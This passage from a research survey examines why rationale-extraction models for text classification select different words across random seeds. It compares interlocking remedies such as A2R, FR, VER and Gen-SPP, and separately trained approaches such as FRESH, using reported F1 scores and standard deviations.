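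Agreement here means the correlation between each explanation and the average of all the others. People agreed more than the models did when only the most important word was counted. When all the words were counted, the models could agree more than people, particularly on news, where the models' average correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion texts. People were slightly more consistent on opinion texts than on news.

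The two groups also relied on different clues. In one news excerpt, readers tended to mark sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "commente" (comments). In an opinion excerpt, readers marked judgemental verbs such as "gausser" (mock), while the models gave more weight to connecting words such as "toutefois" (however). The same text apparently contained enough evidence for each group to reach the right label, as one would expect if texts contain several sufficient rationales.

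Variation between explanations is therefore not by itself a sign of bad training. But the comparison doesn't show that seeds vary only as much as people do. A rationale model selects a small part of the text, so agreement on the most important words is the closer comparison, and the models did worse on that measure. The models were also ordinary classifiers that read the whole text, not rationale models. The study covers only ten excerpts, chosen from those the first 26 readers all labelled the same way, so human agreement may be lower on more ambiguous texts.

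### A test to separate redundancy from failure

Exchanging rationales between runs, suggested as a test of interlocking, could also separate these cases if the rationales are given to people and a new predictor as well as to the other run's predictor. The test should use held-out texts for which two runs predict the same correct label from mostly different words. No study appears to have carried out the full test on rationale models that differ only in seed.

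If both predictors do as well on the exchanged rationales as on their own, the evidence in each selection doesn't depend on the predictor it was trained with. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that each predictor has specialised in the rationales it was trained on.

The new predictor addresses this problem, but if it trains on one run's rationales, it can learn that run's code. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by training their evaluator on random subsets, including each feature with a probability of 0.5. For a 140-word review, that means about 70 words and practically never as few as 20, so the evaluator would not be trained on short rationales. Drawing a different share of the words each time, from a few percent to the full text, would suit the test better. Researchers would also have to check that the new predictor works on short selections, for example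 on phrases that people have marked.

People can then judge whether the words mean anything. Jethani and colleagues had two radiologists rank four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57, although its predictor was 75 percent accurate. For text, different people should read the two rationales, because Dai and colleagues gave both to the same readers, who may have used one to interpret the other.

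Human judgement can't replace the new predictor, however. As *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out, even rationales written by people need not be sufficient for a model. People may also overlook a real statistical clue. The combinations of results would suggest different explanations:

| Other run's predictor | New predictor | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
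| Does well on both | Does well on both | Recognise the label from both | Two sufficient rationales |
| Does badly | Does well on both | Recognise the label from both | Two sufficient rationales, but each predictor has specialised |
| Does badly | Does clearly better on one | Recognise the label more often from one | One run settled on a worse rationale |
| Does badly | Does little better than chance on both | Can't recognise the label | Two different codes |
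| Does well on both | Does well on both | Can't recognise the label | Real patterns in the data that people don't see as evidence |

If two runs have learned the same code, their predictors will also do well on each other's rationales, but the new predictor will not.

Researchers could also use the new predictor to help check how much of the disagreement redundancy explains, by counting the separate sufficient subsets in each text and comparing that count with the average overlap across many pairs of runs. If redundancy is the main cause, texts with one sufficient phrase should have high overlap, and texts with three should have overlap of roughly a third or more. Low overlap on texts with one sufficient phrase would point to failed training instead.

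## Whether better coordination of joint training removes the variation

If runs with different seeds differ because the generator and predictor trap each other in a poor solution, a method that prevents this should make the runs more alike. If they differ because texts contain several sufficient rationales, better coordination may raise the scores, but it would not push two runs toward selecting the same words.

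Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2021 and mostly judge them by their average rationale F1. The spread across seeds is harder to interpret. Suppose that a trapped run has a rationale F1 of 5, a run that escapes has 65, and each run escapes with probability e. Then

mean = 5 + 60 · e

standard deviation = 60 · √(e · (1 − e))

A remedy for lock-in can work and still make results less predictable. If no run escapes lock-in, the standard deviation is 0. If half escape, the mean rises to 35 and the standard deviation to 30. The standard deviation is still 18 when 90 percent escape, and falls to 6 when 99 percent do.

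### Teaching the predictor about words outside the rationale

On the lock-in view, the predictor misjudges words that it has rarely received, so most remedies broaden what it learns from. A2R (attention-to-rationale), the model that Yu and colleagues propose, adds a second predictor during training. A training step works as follows:

1. The generator gives each sentence a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
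2. It draws one sentence, using the weights as probabilities. (To select several words, it takes those with the largest weights instead.)
3. The ordinary predictor predicts the label from the selection alone.
4. The second predictor reads the whole text, with each sentence counting in proportion to its weight.

Write L_hard and L_soft for the two prediction losses, and JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictions differ. The networks then have different objectives:

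ordinary predictor: minimise L_hard + λ · JS

generator and second predictor: minimise L_soft + λ · JS

The generator learns through the second predictor, which is trained to some extent on every sentence. Training on L_soft alone would favour spreading the weight over several sentences, because that gives the second predictor more information. The JS term discourages this. Yu and colleagues discard the second predictor after training, so words outside the rationale still can't affect the prediction.

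In ordinary training on beer reviews, A2R's rationale F1 was higher than RNP's by 4.1 points on aroma and 7.0 on palate, but by only 0.1 on appearance, where Yu and colleagues had seen no severe interlocking. This pattern fits the lock-in view. A2R's standard deviations were between 0.4 and 0.8, but the comparison includes none for RNP, so we can't tell from it whether A2R reduced the spread.

Yu and colleagues also tried starting λ at 0 and raising it to 1 over the first ten passes, which gives the second predictor the most freedom at the start. This should help if runs get trapped early, but the results became slightly worse in almost all settings. The gain on palate may not be general. In *FR*, Liu and colleagues reimplemented A2R to select words instead of sentences, and it scored 57.4 on palate, compared with 65.5 for RNP, though both figures come from a single seed.

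G-RAT, a model from 2024, also has an attention-based guide that reads the full text. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2025) describes the guide as influencing the predictor's output and giving the generator importance scores for the words. In their experiments, Ruggeri and Signorelli trained the guide for ten passes beforehand, so its scores didn't depend on what an untrained generator selected.

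Folded Rationalization (FR) needs no extra network. The generator and predictor share one encoder, which turns words into vectors, and differ only in their final linear layers. The encoder first processes the full text, and the generator's layer turns each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then processes the rationale, and the predictor's layer outputs the label. The predictor therefore uses an encoder that has also learned from the words left out of the rationale, and neither part can learn much faster than the other.

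Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same prediction for all uninformative rationales, and so can't use a hyphen as a code. The proof has a gap. They argue that adding an uninformative word leaves the selection unchanged, and infer that the other words' vectors are unchanged too. But many different vectors can produce the same selection, because a linear layer reduces each long vector to a single probability. Even a correct proof would exclude only meaningless rationales, without determining which of several good ones a run selects.

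### Disturbing the selection during training

Other methods change the words that the predictor receives. The noise-injection method of 2023 builds a vocabulary from the dataset and uses hand-written rules to find selected words that probably carry no meaning, such as punctuation. It randomly replaces some of them with meaningful words, so a code based on commas becomes unreliable. In their cross-entropy study, Liu and colleagues object that the inserted word may make the prediction succeed, in which case the generator gets credit for its original selection, which didn't contain that word.

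Their own method, vicinal evaluation rationalization (VER), drops each selected word with probability p during training and adds the same number of randomly chosen unselected words from the same text. With p = 0.3 and 20 selected words, the predictor receives about 14 of those words and 6 others. The predictor therefore learns to judge selections close to the current one.

VER assumes that the best rationale is close to one the generator has already found. Suppose a run is stuck on the first sentence of a 140-word beer review, and the 17 words about palate are all elsewhere. On average, fewer than one of the 6 random words would be among those 17. VER could help a run that has found half of the right passage, but it gives the predictor little training on passages far from the current selection.

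MGR, also from 2023, trains several generators with one predictor. If one generator starts badly, the predictor still learns from the selections of the others. All the generators eventually select the same words, so Ruggeri and Signorelli keep only the first after training. Sharing a predictor can therefore lead different generators to the same selections, but separate runs don't share one, and MGR's scores differ considerably between runs.

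### Slowing down the predictor

In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, the only change to RNP is a lower learning rate for the predictor. The two-sentence game already suggests one reason why this could help: a slower predictor gives the generator time to find the better sentence. Their own argument concerns the predictor's Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. For a rationale Z1 from a negative text and Z2 from a positive one,

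distance(Z1, Z2) ≥ (1 − error1 − error2) / L

where the errors are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. If both errors are 0.1 and L is 10, the rationales can be as close as 0.08. With L = 2, they must be at least 0.4 apart. In hotel reviews, random selections from positive and negative texts were much closer together than the passages that people had marked. A predictor with a small L can therefore be confident only if the generator selects words with clearly different meanings.

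To check this, Liu and colleagues limited the constant directly with spectral normalization, which caps how much a layer can stretch its input. Rationale quality improved on all three datasets. A low learning rate is meant to have the same effect without a fixed cap. The theorem assumes that distant rationales are probably informative, which a code using two very different words would violate. It also gives no basis for preferring one informative rationale over another.

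The paper contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete. In those networks, researchers slow down the generator to help training reach any stable state. A rationale model easily reaches a stable state but has difficulty reaching a good one.

The best evidence on learning rates is still the experiment in *FR*, which Liu and colleagues ran on beer aroma with five rates for each network. The table gives RNP's rationale F1 for every combination, with the rates in thousandths:

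| Generator's rate | Predictor 0.10 | Predictor 0.25 | Predictor 0.50 | Predictor 0.75 | Predictor 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| 0.75 | 72.1 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 50.5 |
| 0.50 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 46.0 | 41.5 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| 0.10 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

F1 scores range from 34.5 to 72.9, so changing only the learning rates can make RNP look good or bad. F1 averages 62.6 when the predictor has the lower rate, 51.0 when the rates are equal, and 45.2 when the predictor has the higher rate. Lowering the predictor's rate from 1.00 to 0.10 improved F1 by 8 to 22 points at every generator rate.

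Individual cells are less reliable, because all of the paper's experiments used the same seed. The standard deviation of the 25 cells is 10.1, about the same as the 10.4 across RNP's seeds on aroma in the cross-entropy study. Chance could easily explain small differences between neighbouring cells, but it is unlikely to produce the same trend in all five rows.

The grid also changes the comparison between FR and RNP. In the paper's main results on aroma, FR scored 73.4 and RNP 58.1. The RNP score matches the best cell with equal learning rates, so the baseline probably used them. With a slower predictor, RNP reached 72.9, which cut FR's lead from 15.3 points to 0.5. That score is partly luck because it is the best of 25 cells, and finding it required human annotations. But much of FR's advantage on aroma may come from balancing how fast the two parts learn.

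### Spread across five seeds on beer and hotel reviews

The cross-entropy study allows the fairest comparison with RNP. Liu and colleagues gave four other methods the settings they had tuned for RNP and the same five seeds. Apart from noise injection and VER, the methods are DMR, which makes the rationale's features and predictions resemble those of the full text, and A2I, which trains the predictor against an attacker. The table gives the mean rationale F1 and, in brackets, the standard deviation:

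| Dataset | RNP | Noise injection | DMR | A2I | VER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 66.8 (1.7) | 66.7 (1.2) | 67.1 (1.3) | 72.0 (1.5) |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 68.8 (5.6) | 67.2 (4.5) | 67.6 (2.5) | 70.0 (3.1) |
| Beer, palate | 51.2 (4.0) | 53.3 (4.9) | 52.0 (4.6) | 55.8 (4.1) | 59.9 (4.7) |
| Hotel, location | 52.6 (1.9) | 52.5 (1.9) | 52.9 (3.5) | 53.1 (2.2) | 56.1 (0.4) |
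| Hotel, service | 46.8 (1.4) | 46.3 (1.4) | 46.9 (2.6) | 47.1 (1.5) | 48.0 (0.6) |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 35.7 (0.6) | 35.9 (1.3) | 36.5 (0.7) | 38.3 (0.7) |

All four methods varied less than RNP on aroma, the dataset where RNP varied most. On the other five datasets, the average standard deviation was 2.0 for RNP, 2.1 for noise injection, 2.6 for DMR, 2.0 for A2I and 1.6 for VER. The apparent stabilising effect therefore comes mostly from aroma.

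With five runs each and roughly normal scores, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only three of the 24 comparisons with RNP meet this standard: A2I and VER on aroma, and VER on hotel location. Chance alone would produce about one, and the two aroma results rely on the same five RNP runs.

The palate results fit the lock-in view least well. Yu and colleagues found RNP easiest to trap on this aspect, so the remedies should help most there. VER did raise the mean by 8.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But scores varied slightly more across seeds with all four methods than with RNP, so if lock-in was holding RNP back on palate, removing some of it didn't make the results more consistent.

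Noise injection also made label accuracy on aroma less steady, with a standard deviation of 7.1 compared with 2.4 for RNP. The ratio of these two deviations is about 3.0, just below the 3.1 ratio.

VER's result with BERT looks more like partial escape. On beer appearance, it had a mean rationale F1 of 47.2 and a standard deviation of 7.9, compared with 25.2 and 1.7 for RNP in the other group's paper. VER's mean was nearly twice as high, but its standard deviation was more than four times as large. This would be expected if RNP runs with BERT almost always got stuck and VER helped some runs more than others. Differences between the two papers' set-ups could also have contributed.

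FR may be steadier than any of these methods on aroma. In their submission checklist, Liu and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds of 1.2 on appearance and 0.7 on aroma, presumably for FR's rationale F1. But they don't give matching figures for RNP. Comparing FR's figures with the 10.4 from the later paper would mix two set-ups, and RNP may have been steadier in the earlier one.

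### Searching for a generator instead of training it

Ruggeri and Signorelli abandon gradient training for the generator. Their model, Gen-SPP, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. One run works like this:

1. Create 50 generators with random weights.
2. For each generator, train a new predictor for three passes while the generator stays fixed.
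3. Give each generator a fitness score for accurate predictions and short rationales.
4. Choose pairs, with fitter generators more likely to be chosen, and create new generators by exchanging parts of their weights and adding small random changes.
5. Train predictors for the new generators, keep the fittest 25 from the old and new ones, and draw another 25 at random, again favouring the fitter ones.
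6. Repeat from step 4 for 100 generations.

The fitness score depends on √((1 − Ω) · (1 − L)), where L is the prediction loss and Ω is the penalty on the rationale. If L = 0 and Ω = 1, the root is 0, whereas two values of 0.5 give 0.5. An ordinary sum would rate these two generators equally. (As printed, the formula gives the highest fitness to generators whose prediction loss is above a threshold, which is presumably a misprint.)

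Each generator gets a new predictor, so a bad selection can't persist just because an old predictor had adapted to it. That alone would not solve the problem, because Yu and colleagues' concavity theorem already assumes a fully adapted predictor. But combining generators allows larger steps than gradient training does.

Ruggeri and Signorelli compared Gen-SPP with FR, MGR, G-RAT and MCD, which has an extra predictor for the full text, using five seeds each. They avoided the beer and hotel reviews because of overlap between the training and test data, small test sets and annotations by only one person. One of their datasets consists of 20-character strings that each contain one of three patterns: aba, baa or abc. The other, HateXplain, contains social media posts labelled for hate speech, here limited to 30 words. For HateXplain they also varied the target length of the rationale. The table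 gives rationale F1, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Strings | HateXplain, target 10% | Target 16% | Target 22% | Target 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 54.1 (4.0) | 22.5 (14.6) | 27.3 (13.4) | 31.2 (2.6) | 29.4 (1.3) |
| MGR | 50.3 (11.2) | 28.1 (11.0) | 31.6 (5.6) | 29.4 (4.8) | 27.0 (3.3) |
| MCD | 65.7 (3.8) | 21.2 (15.0) | 25.6 (7.0) | 27.9 (1.7) | 26.0 (0.8) |
| G-RAT | 50.2 (7.8) | 40.4 (3.3) | 38.5 (2.3) | 36.2 (1.6) | 32.2 (1.0) |

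Gen-SPP, which needs no target, scored 76.0 (standard deviation 0.6) on the strings and 42.6 (0.7) on HateXplain. Its standard deviation is by far the smallest on the strings, and on HateXplain only MCD with its longest rationales comes close. The comparison includes no RNP runs, so it doesn't measure how much any of the methods improves on the basic model.

Ruggeri and Signorelli designed the strings to have only one sufficient rationale. They mixed in pieces of the other patterns so that part of a pattern should not be enough to determine the label. Redundancy in the text therefore can't explain why MGR's and G-RAT's scores vary so much. Both models also predicted the labels well, since every method had a label F1 of at least 99.

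The likely explanation is that the generator uses a code. It reads the whole string, so it can detect the pattern and signal it with fewer characters, such as "ba", "aa" or "bc". Even Gen-SPP selected only 2.3 characters on average, although the patterns are three characters long. A remedy for lock-in does not favour any one of these signals over the others.

Gen-SPP may use a simple signal on HateXplain too. It learned to select nothing in posts without hate speech, which Ruggeri and Signorelli regard as useful flexibility. Selecting nothing is natural for such posts, but the predictor can then classify them from the empty selection alone, which means the generator has in effect already classified them.

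The search is also slow. A HateXplain run took about 78 minutes, compared with about 4 for the other models. Training roughly 20 ordinary models in that time and keeping the one with the best objective would probably reduce the spread too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of Gen-SPP's steadiness comes from removing lock-in and how much from trying thousands of combinations. The networks were also very small, and the method may not scale to BERT.

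### The effect of rationale length

On HateXplain, all four gradient-trained models varied more as the target length decreased. FR's standard deviation rose from 1.3 at a target of 28 percent to 14.6 at 10 percent, where it selected fewer than two words per post. The standard deviation of its label F1 was only 1.2 at that target. A standard deviation published for one setting would therefore be a poor guide to FR's stability in others.

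Redundancy should produce this effect, because a tight limit forces the generator to choose between alternatives that it could include together under a looser one. On the strings, which should have no real redundancy, reducing the target from 15 to 10 percent had no consistent effect, as the spread increased for FR and G-RAT and decreased for MGR and MCD. But short rationales are also harder to learn, and an average F1 of 22.5 suggests that some FR runs selected very poor words.

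Rationale length also affects the comparison with Gen-SPP. Annotators marked an average of 1.6 words per post, while the other models selected about 3.4 at the 22 percent target in Ruggeri and Signorelli's main comparison. At the 10 percent target, G-RAT's mean was only 2.2 points below Gen-SPP's, but its standard deviation was more than four times as large. Shorter rationales explain most of the difference in the mean but not in the standard deviation.

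### Runs that start in a trap

Ruggeri and Signorelli also repeated the test from *FR* in which the generator first learns to signal the label through the first word. They pretrained it in this way for different numbers of passes and then trained the whole model on HateXplain. Rationale F1 changed as follows:

| Model | No pretraining | 5 passes | 10 passes | 15 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
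| FR | 31.2 (2.6) | 14.9 (7.5) | 7.2 (2.3) | 8.2 (1.5) | 8.5 (2.2) |
| MGR | 29.4 (4.8) | 21.8 (9.6) | 14.5 (4.8) | 10.9 (5.5) | 13.3 (4.3) |
| MCD | 27.9 (1.7) | 22.7 (9.0) | 13.9 (10.1) | 11.0 (8.0) | 16.6 (9.5) |
| G-RAT | 36.2 (1.6) | 33.5 (1.2) | 34.3 (1.2) | 33.4 (2.3) | 33.7 (1.1) |

FR's spread follows the pattern in the escape calculation: it is small when most runs succeed, large when only some do, and small again when almost all are trapped. MGR's spread rises and falls in a similar way. This is the clearest evidence that lock-in can cause variation between seeds, at least when ordinary starting points lie near the boundary. A small standard deviation can also be misleading, since FR varies less between seeds after 15 passes of bad pretraining than after none.

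These results also limit the earlier claims for FR. In Liu and colleagues' tests on palate, FR still had a rationale F1 of 51.0 after the strongest pretraining of the generator, while RNP fell to 8.8. When they pretrained the predictor on first sentences for 20 passes, FR scored 52.9, while RNP and A2R both scored 0.6. Sharing an encoder evidently helps in some settings but not on HateXplain.

G-RAT recovered on HateXplain but not always on the strings. After 20 passes of pretraining, its label F1 on the strings averaged 67.0, with a standard deviation of 40.3. Three nearly perfect runs and two that always guess the same class, which scores about 17, would give almost exactly these figures.

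Ruggeri and Signorelli first tested Gen-SPP in an easier setting, where only one of its 50 generators had the bad pretraining. It scored 42.8 (0.7) on HateXplain after 150 generations. They then started all 50 from noisy copies of the badly pretrained generator, and the score after 100 generations was 35.5 (0.5). The search could therefore usually escape the bad starting point, but its rationales were worse than in the first test.

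### How papers choose and report runs

The way a paper selects its runs can hide variation. Yu and colleagues chose both their settings and the models to report by accuracy on held-out data. This is fair because it doesn't use the human annotations, but it may favour a run whose rationale accurately encodes the label over one whose rationale is meaningful. Testing with a single seed can't show that a method is stable across seeds, because the method can do well on six datasets with one seed and fail on any of them with the next. Liu and colleagues defend the single seed in *FR* by arguing that testing several aspects and datasets is "sufficient to verify the stability of the models".

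The cross-entropy study, which uses five seeds, is more careful. But Liu and colleagues describe the training of Inter-RAT, another method in their comparison, as "very unstable" without reporting how many runs failed. Dai and Goebel's ten-seed figures from 2026 don't cover rationale quality.

These spreads don't measure how much the rationales from different runs overlap, and better scores guarantee only slightly more overlap. On beer appearance, RNP found about 60 percent of the marked words and VER about 64 percent. Given the lengths of their rationales, two average RNP runs must overlap by at least about 0.14, and two average VER runs by at least about 0.22. Random selections of that length would overlap by about 0.08. VER runs with different seeds could therefore still select mostly different words, even though VER's rationale F1 varied by only 1.5 points.

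## Whether training the two parts separately removes the variation

Jain and colleagues avoid the coordination problem by training the generator and predictor separately. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), is the separately trained model whose label scores hardly varied between seeds on SST. But it takes its rationales from an ordinary classifier's word scores, which can also change with the seed.

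### How FRESH selects a rationale

FRESH needs only the labels of the training texts, like RNP, but it uses them twice:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Use this classifier to give every word an importance score.
3. Keep a fixed number k of words, either the k with the highest scores or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.
4. Train a new predictor on these rationales alone.

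Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of score. The attention score is the weight that the classifier's summary token gives to a word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over that layer's heads. The summary token is an extra token at the start of the text, and the classifier predicts the label from its vector. The gradient score measures how much a small change in the word's vector changes the output. They also trained a separate generator to imitate the selections from step 3, but this didn't improve the results.

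If k = 2 and the seven words of "a gripping plot and a superb cast" have scores of .04, .26, .17, .05, .03, .27 and .18, the two highest-scoring words are "gripping" and "superb". The best two-word span is "superb cast", with a total of .45, just ahead of "gripping plot" with .43.

### What separate training guarantees

This procedure removes several suspected causes of instability. It samples no masks, has no penalties to tune, and can't collapse because k is fixed. The generator and predictor can't keep each other in a poor solution, because the rationales are final before the predictor starts training. Retraining only the predictor with a new seed leaves every rationale unchanged.

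The guarantee about excluded words still holds for the final predictor, which receives only the rationale, but not for the first classifier. Jain and colleagues point out that the scores may not identify the words the first classifier actually used. Poor scores will produce a poor rationale, but it will still show everything the final predictor read. Jain and colleagues also concede that the method can't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale.

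In principle, a selection could still reveal the label, because the first classifier reads the whole text and its scores may depend on its prediction. But unlike joint training, FRESH doesn't reward the generator for encoding the label in its selections.

Ruggeri and Signorelli object that FRESH relies on a heuristic and that nothing the predictor learns can improve the selection. A poor choice of heuristic can lower performance. With spans on SST, attention scores led to an average label F1 of .81 and gradient scores to .70, and each varied by no more than .03 across seeds. The gradient version was therefore consistently worse, and its small spread does not show that it found the best words.

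Two FRESH runs could select quite different parts of a film review without much effect on accuracy, so stable accuracy does not mean that the rationales are stable. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people guessed the labels of 100 film reviews from rationales covering about 30 percent of the text. They were right for 92 percent of the reviews with FRESH's spans and 88 percent with the rationales from Lei and colleagues' model. Even with a randomly chosen span, they were right for 84 percent.

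### A single model that scores its own words

Brinner and Zarrieß remove the separate predictor instead. One BERT model classifies the full text and, in the same pass, outputs a mask for each possible label, with values between 0 and 1. Training teaches it to classify as usual. It also improves the mask for the correct label as follows:

1. Make one altered text that keeps the words with high mask values and fades the others towards an uninformative vector.
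2. Make a second altered text that does the reverse.
3. Let the same model classify both.
4. Adjust the mask so that the model recognises the label from the first text but not from the second.

If M(x) stands for the model's prediction from the text x, the objective for a text with label c is, apart from the weights of the terms,

loss(M(x), c) + loss(M(kept words), c) + max(0, P(c | other words) − α) + penalties

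where α is a probability low enough to count as not recognising the label. The penalties favour short and smooth masks.

The masks are smooth because each word passes part of its score on to its neighbours. A word with score w adds

w · exp(−d² / σ)

to the score of a word d positions away, and a sigmoid turns each total into a mask value. The model chooses σ for each word, and a penalty pulls it towards 3. At that value, the next word receives 72 percent of the score, the one after it 26 percent, and the third 5 percent. This favours phrases without the continuity penalty that Brinner and Zarrieß blame for collapse in other models.

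The method needs no sampling, and the classifier doesn't learn from the altered texts, so it can't adapt to a bad selection as RNP's predictor can. Training the mask can still affect the classifier indirectly, because the two share an encoder. But the classifier predicts from the full text, so the method loses the exclusion guarantee.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labelled with the hypotheses they address. For the rationale F1 below, they selected as many words in each text as the annotators had marked:

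| Method | INAS, label F1 | INAS, rationale F1 | Film reviews, label F1 | Film reviews, rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | .222 | – | .312 |
| RNP with BERT | .675 | .270 | .930 | .508 |
| A2R | .686 | .264 | .955 | .486 |
| Single model | .710 | .415 | .975 | .527 |
| Ordinary classifier with a network that predicts its masks | .748 | .402 | .965 | .534 |
| Trained on human rationales | .730 | .509 | .980 | .626 |

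On INAS, the single model's rationales agree with the annotators far better than those of RNP and A2R, partly because some abstracts address several hypotheses. The single model has a mask for each hypothesis, while RNP and A2R select one set of words for all of them. On film reviews, where each text has only one label, the single model leads RNP by just 1.9 points. In Liu and colleagues' cross-entropy study, RNP's standard deviation across seeds was larger than 1.9 points on all three beer datasets.

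The method in the fifth row separates classification from explanation. It fits a mask to each training text to explain an ordinary classifier, then trains a second network to predict such masks. Its rationale F1 is close to the single model's on both datasets, so combining the two tasks in one model may not matter much.

The single model did better than RNP when Brinner and Zarrieß tested whether the classifier depends on the selected words. They removed the highest-scoring words in steps of 5 percent, from 5 to 95 percent of the text, and averaged the drop in the correct label's probability. The drop was .80 on film reviews and .57 on INAS, compared with .21 and .30 for RNP. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what the classifier uses, but it is an average over many texts and doesn't guarantee this for each prediction.

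Brinner and Zarrieß describe their training as stable, but they report no spread across seeds. After each pass through the data, they measured how well each model's rationales agreed with human annotations on validation texts, and they tested the version that agreed best. A run that found good words and later lost them would therefore be tested at its best version. This selection uses human rationales, although the training doesn't. They mention high variance between training runs on INAS and attribute their small lead over the ordinary classifier on film reviews to the same kind of variance.

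### Word scores from different seeds

Both FRESH and the single model depend on which words a full-text classifier treats as important. Madhyastha and Jain's *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, an early study of how seeds affect this, trained convolutional and recurrent networks with ten seeds each. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed between seeds, although the standard deviation of accuracy on film reviews was only about 1 point. Attention scores, gradient scores and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, were similarly unstable.

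It is unclear whether "40 to 60 percent" means a Jaccard distance or a plain share of the words. The overlap between runs would be .40 to .60 in the first case and .25 to .43 in the second. Both ranges are well above the .11 expected by chance for the top fifth of the words, which the study's comparisons use.

Classifiers built on pretrained models agree somewhat better. Zafar and colleagues compared the quarter of the words with the highest gradient scores in pairs of classifiers that had different initial weights. The overlap averaged .68 over four datasets and four pretrained encoders, compared with about .14 by chance. For BERT on a version of SST it was .63, or roughly three of the top four words in common in a 16-word sentence.

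Much of this agreement may come from the encoder rather than from what the classifier learned about the task. Zafar and colleagues also compared the first model of each pair with a copy that had random, untrained layers above the encoder. The overlap averaged .69, as high as between the two trained models. Gradient scores can therefore look fairly stable even when they are weak evidence of why the model chose a label.

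The strongest evidence of instability comes from *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CamemBERT, a French pretrained model, to separate news from opinion articles, using the same 8,000 texts with 200 different seeds. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4 and 96.6 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant on the test set. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain these models' predictions on two short news texts.

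The correlation between explanations from different seeds was .15 for one text and .42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. Including the less accurate models hardly changed these values, so bad runs did not cause the low correlations. In one example, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation from a third emphasised political actors such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne". All three models classified the text correctly. These results show that equally accurate models can have very different explanations, but two texts are far too few to estimate a typical correlation.

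Wu and Ong report a milder effect in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021). When they retrained BERT with a different initialization, the word scores changed only to a limited extent, but they changed more in longer sentences. They compared only two seeds and, as Bogaert's group later objected, didn't check that the two models were equally accurate.

Studies disagree partly because they use different texts and tasks. Loncour and colleagues trained 100 models with different seeds on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", with the name as the label. All the models were perfectly accurate and gave almost identical explanations. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about .7.

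This figure isn't directly comparable with the .15 and .42, because averaging removes noise. If any two explanations have a correlation of r, one explanation and the mean of many others have a correlation of about √r. A value of .7 therefore corresponds to about .49 between two models, slightly above the higher value for the two news texts. The experiment supports the view that redundancy matters, because seeds agree when a single word decides the label. But it also shows that explanations can vary when no word in the text is real evidence.

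Differences between seeds may also arise because the models rely on different words or because the scoring method exaggerates small differences between the models. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) therefore tests whether models that work similarly inside also get similar scores. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* found that its own scoring method, ALTI, gave more consistent results across ten versions of BERT than gradient-based methods did, so at least some of the variation depends on the method. Either cause would change the rationale in FRESH.

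### How much FRESH's rationales may vary

No published work appears to measure how much FRESH's rationales overlap across seeds. Jain and colleagues report only label scores across five seeds, and they don't say whether they retrained the first classifier for each one. If they didn't, the rationales were the same every time and the reported spread reflects only variation in the final predictor. Later work that reuses FRESH, such as *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), evaluates it by predictive performance.

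The closest available evidence comes from Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. They kept only the highest-scoring words from each of 100 equally accurate models, much as FRESH does. For a 51-word text with a limit of seven words per explanation, the 100 explanations used just 10 different words when they trained only the classification layers and froze the encoder. Any two selections of seven from the same ten words must share at least four, so the overlap could not fall below .40. When they trained the entire network, the explanations used most of the words in the text. That removes the guaranteed minimum, although some of those words may have appeared for only a few seeds.

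Jain and colleagues' implementation of FRESH lies between these cases, because they trained only the top two layers of each encoder. If these were the last two layers of the pretrained network, all layers below the one that supplies the attention scores were identical across seeds. The rationales may therefore have been more stable than those of a fully trained model. Training the whole network to gain accuracy could reduce that stability.

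The cut-off in step 3 can also turn a small change in scores into a different rationale. In the earlier example, suppose another seed moves .02 from "superb" to "gripping". The scores from the two seeds still correlate at .99, but "gripping plot" now totals .45 and "superb cast" .43, so the selected span changes completely. Selecting the two highest-scoring words instead would still give "gripping" and "superb". Spans are easier to read than separate words, but they may be less stable when a text contains several good phrases.

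Selecting whole sentences instead of words might reduce the variation. In one comparison, *More Than Words* (2021) found that two equivalent models had the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases. Sentence scores were more stable than word scores in most of its tests, but not on every dataset or with every scoring method. However, texts have far fewer sentences than words, so identical selections are more likely by chance.

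Separate training does offer a way to reduce the variation directly. FRESH accepts any word scores, so one could train several first classifiers and average their scores before making the cut. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of m seeds have a correlation of about

m · r / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

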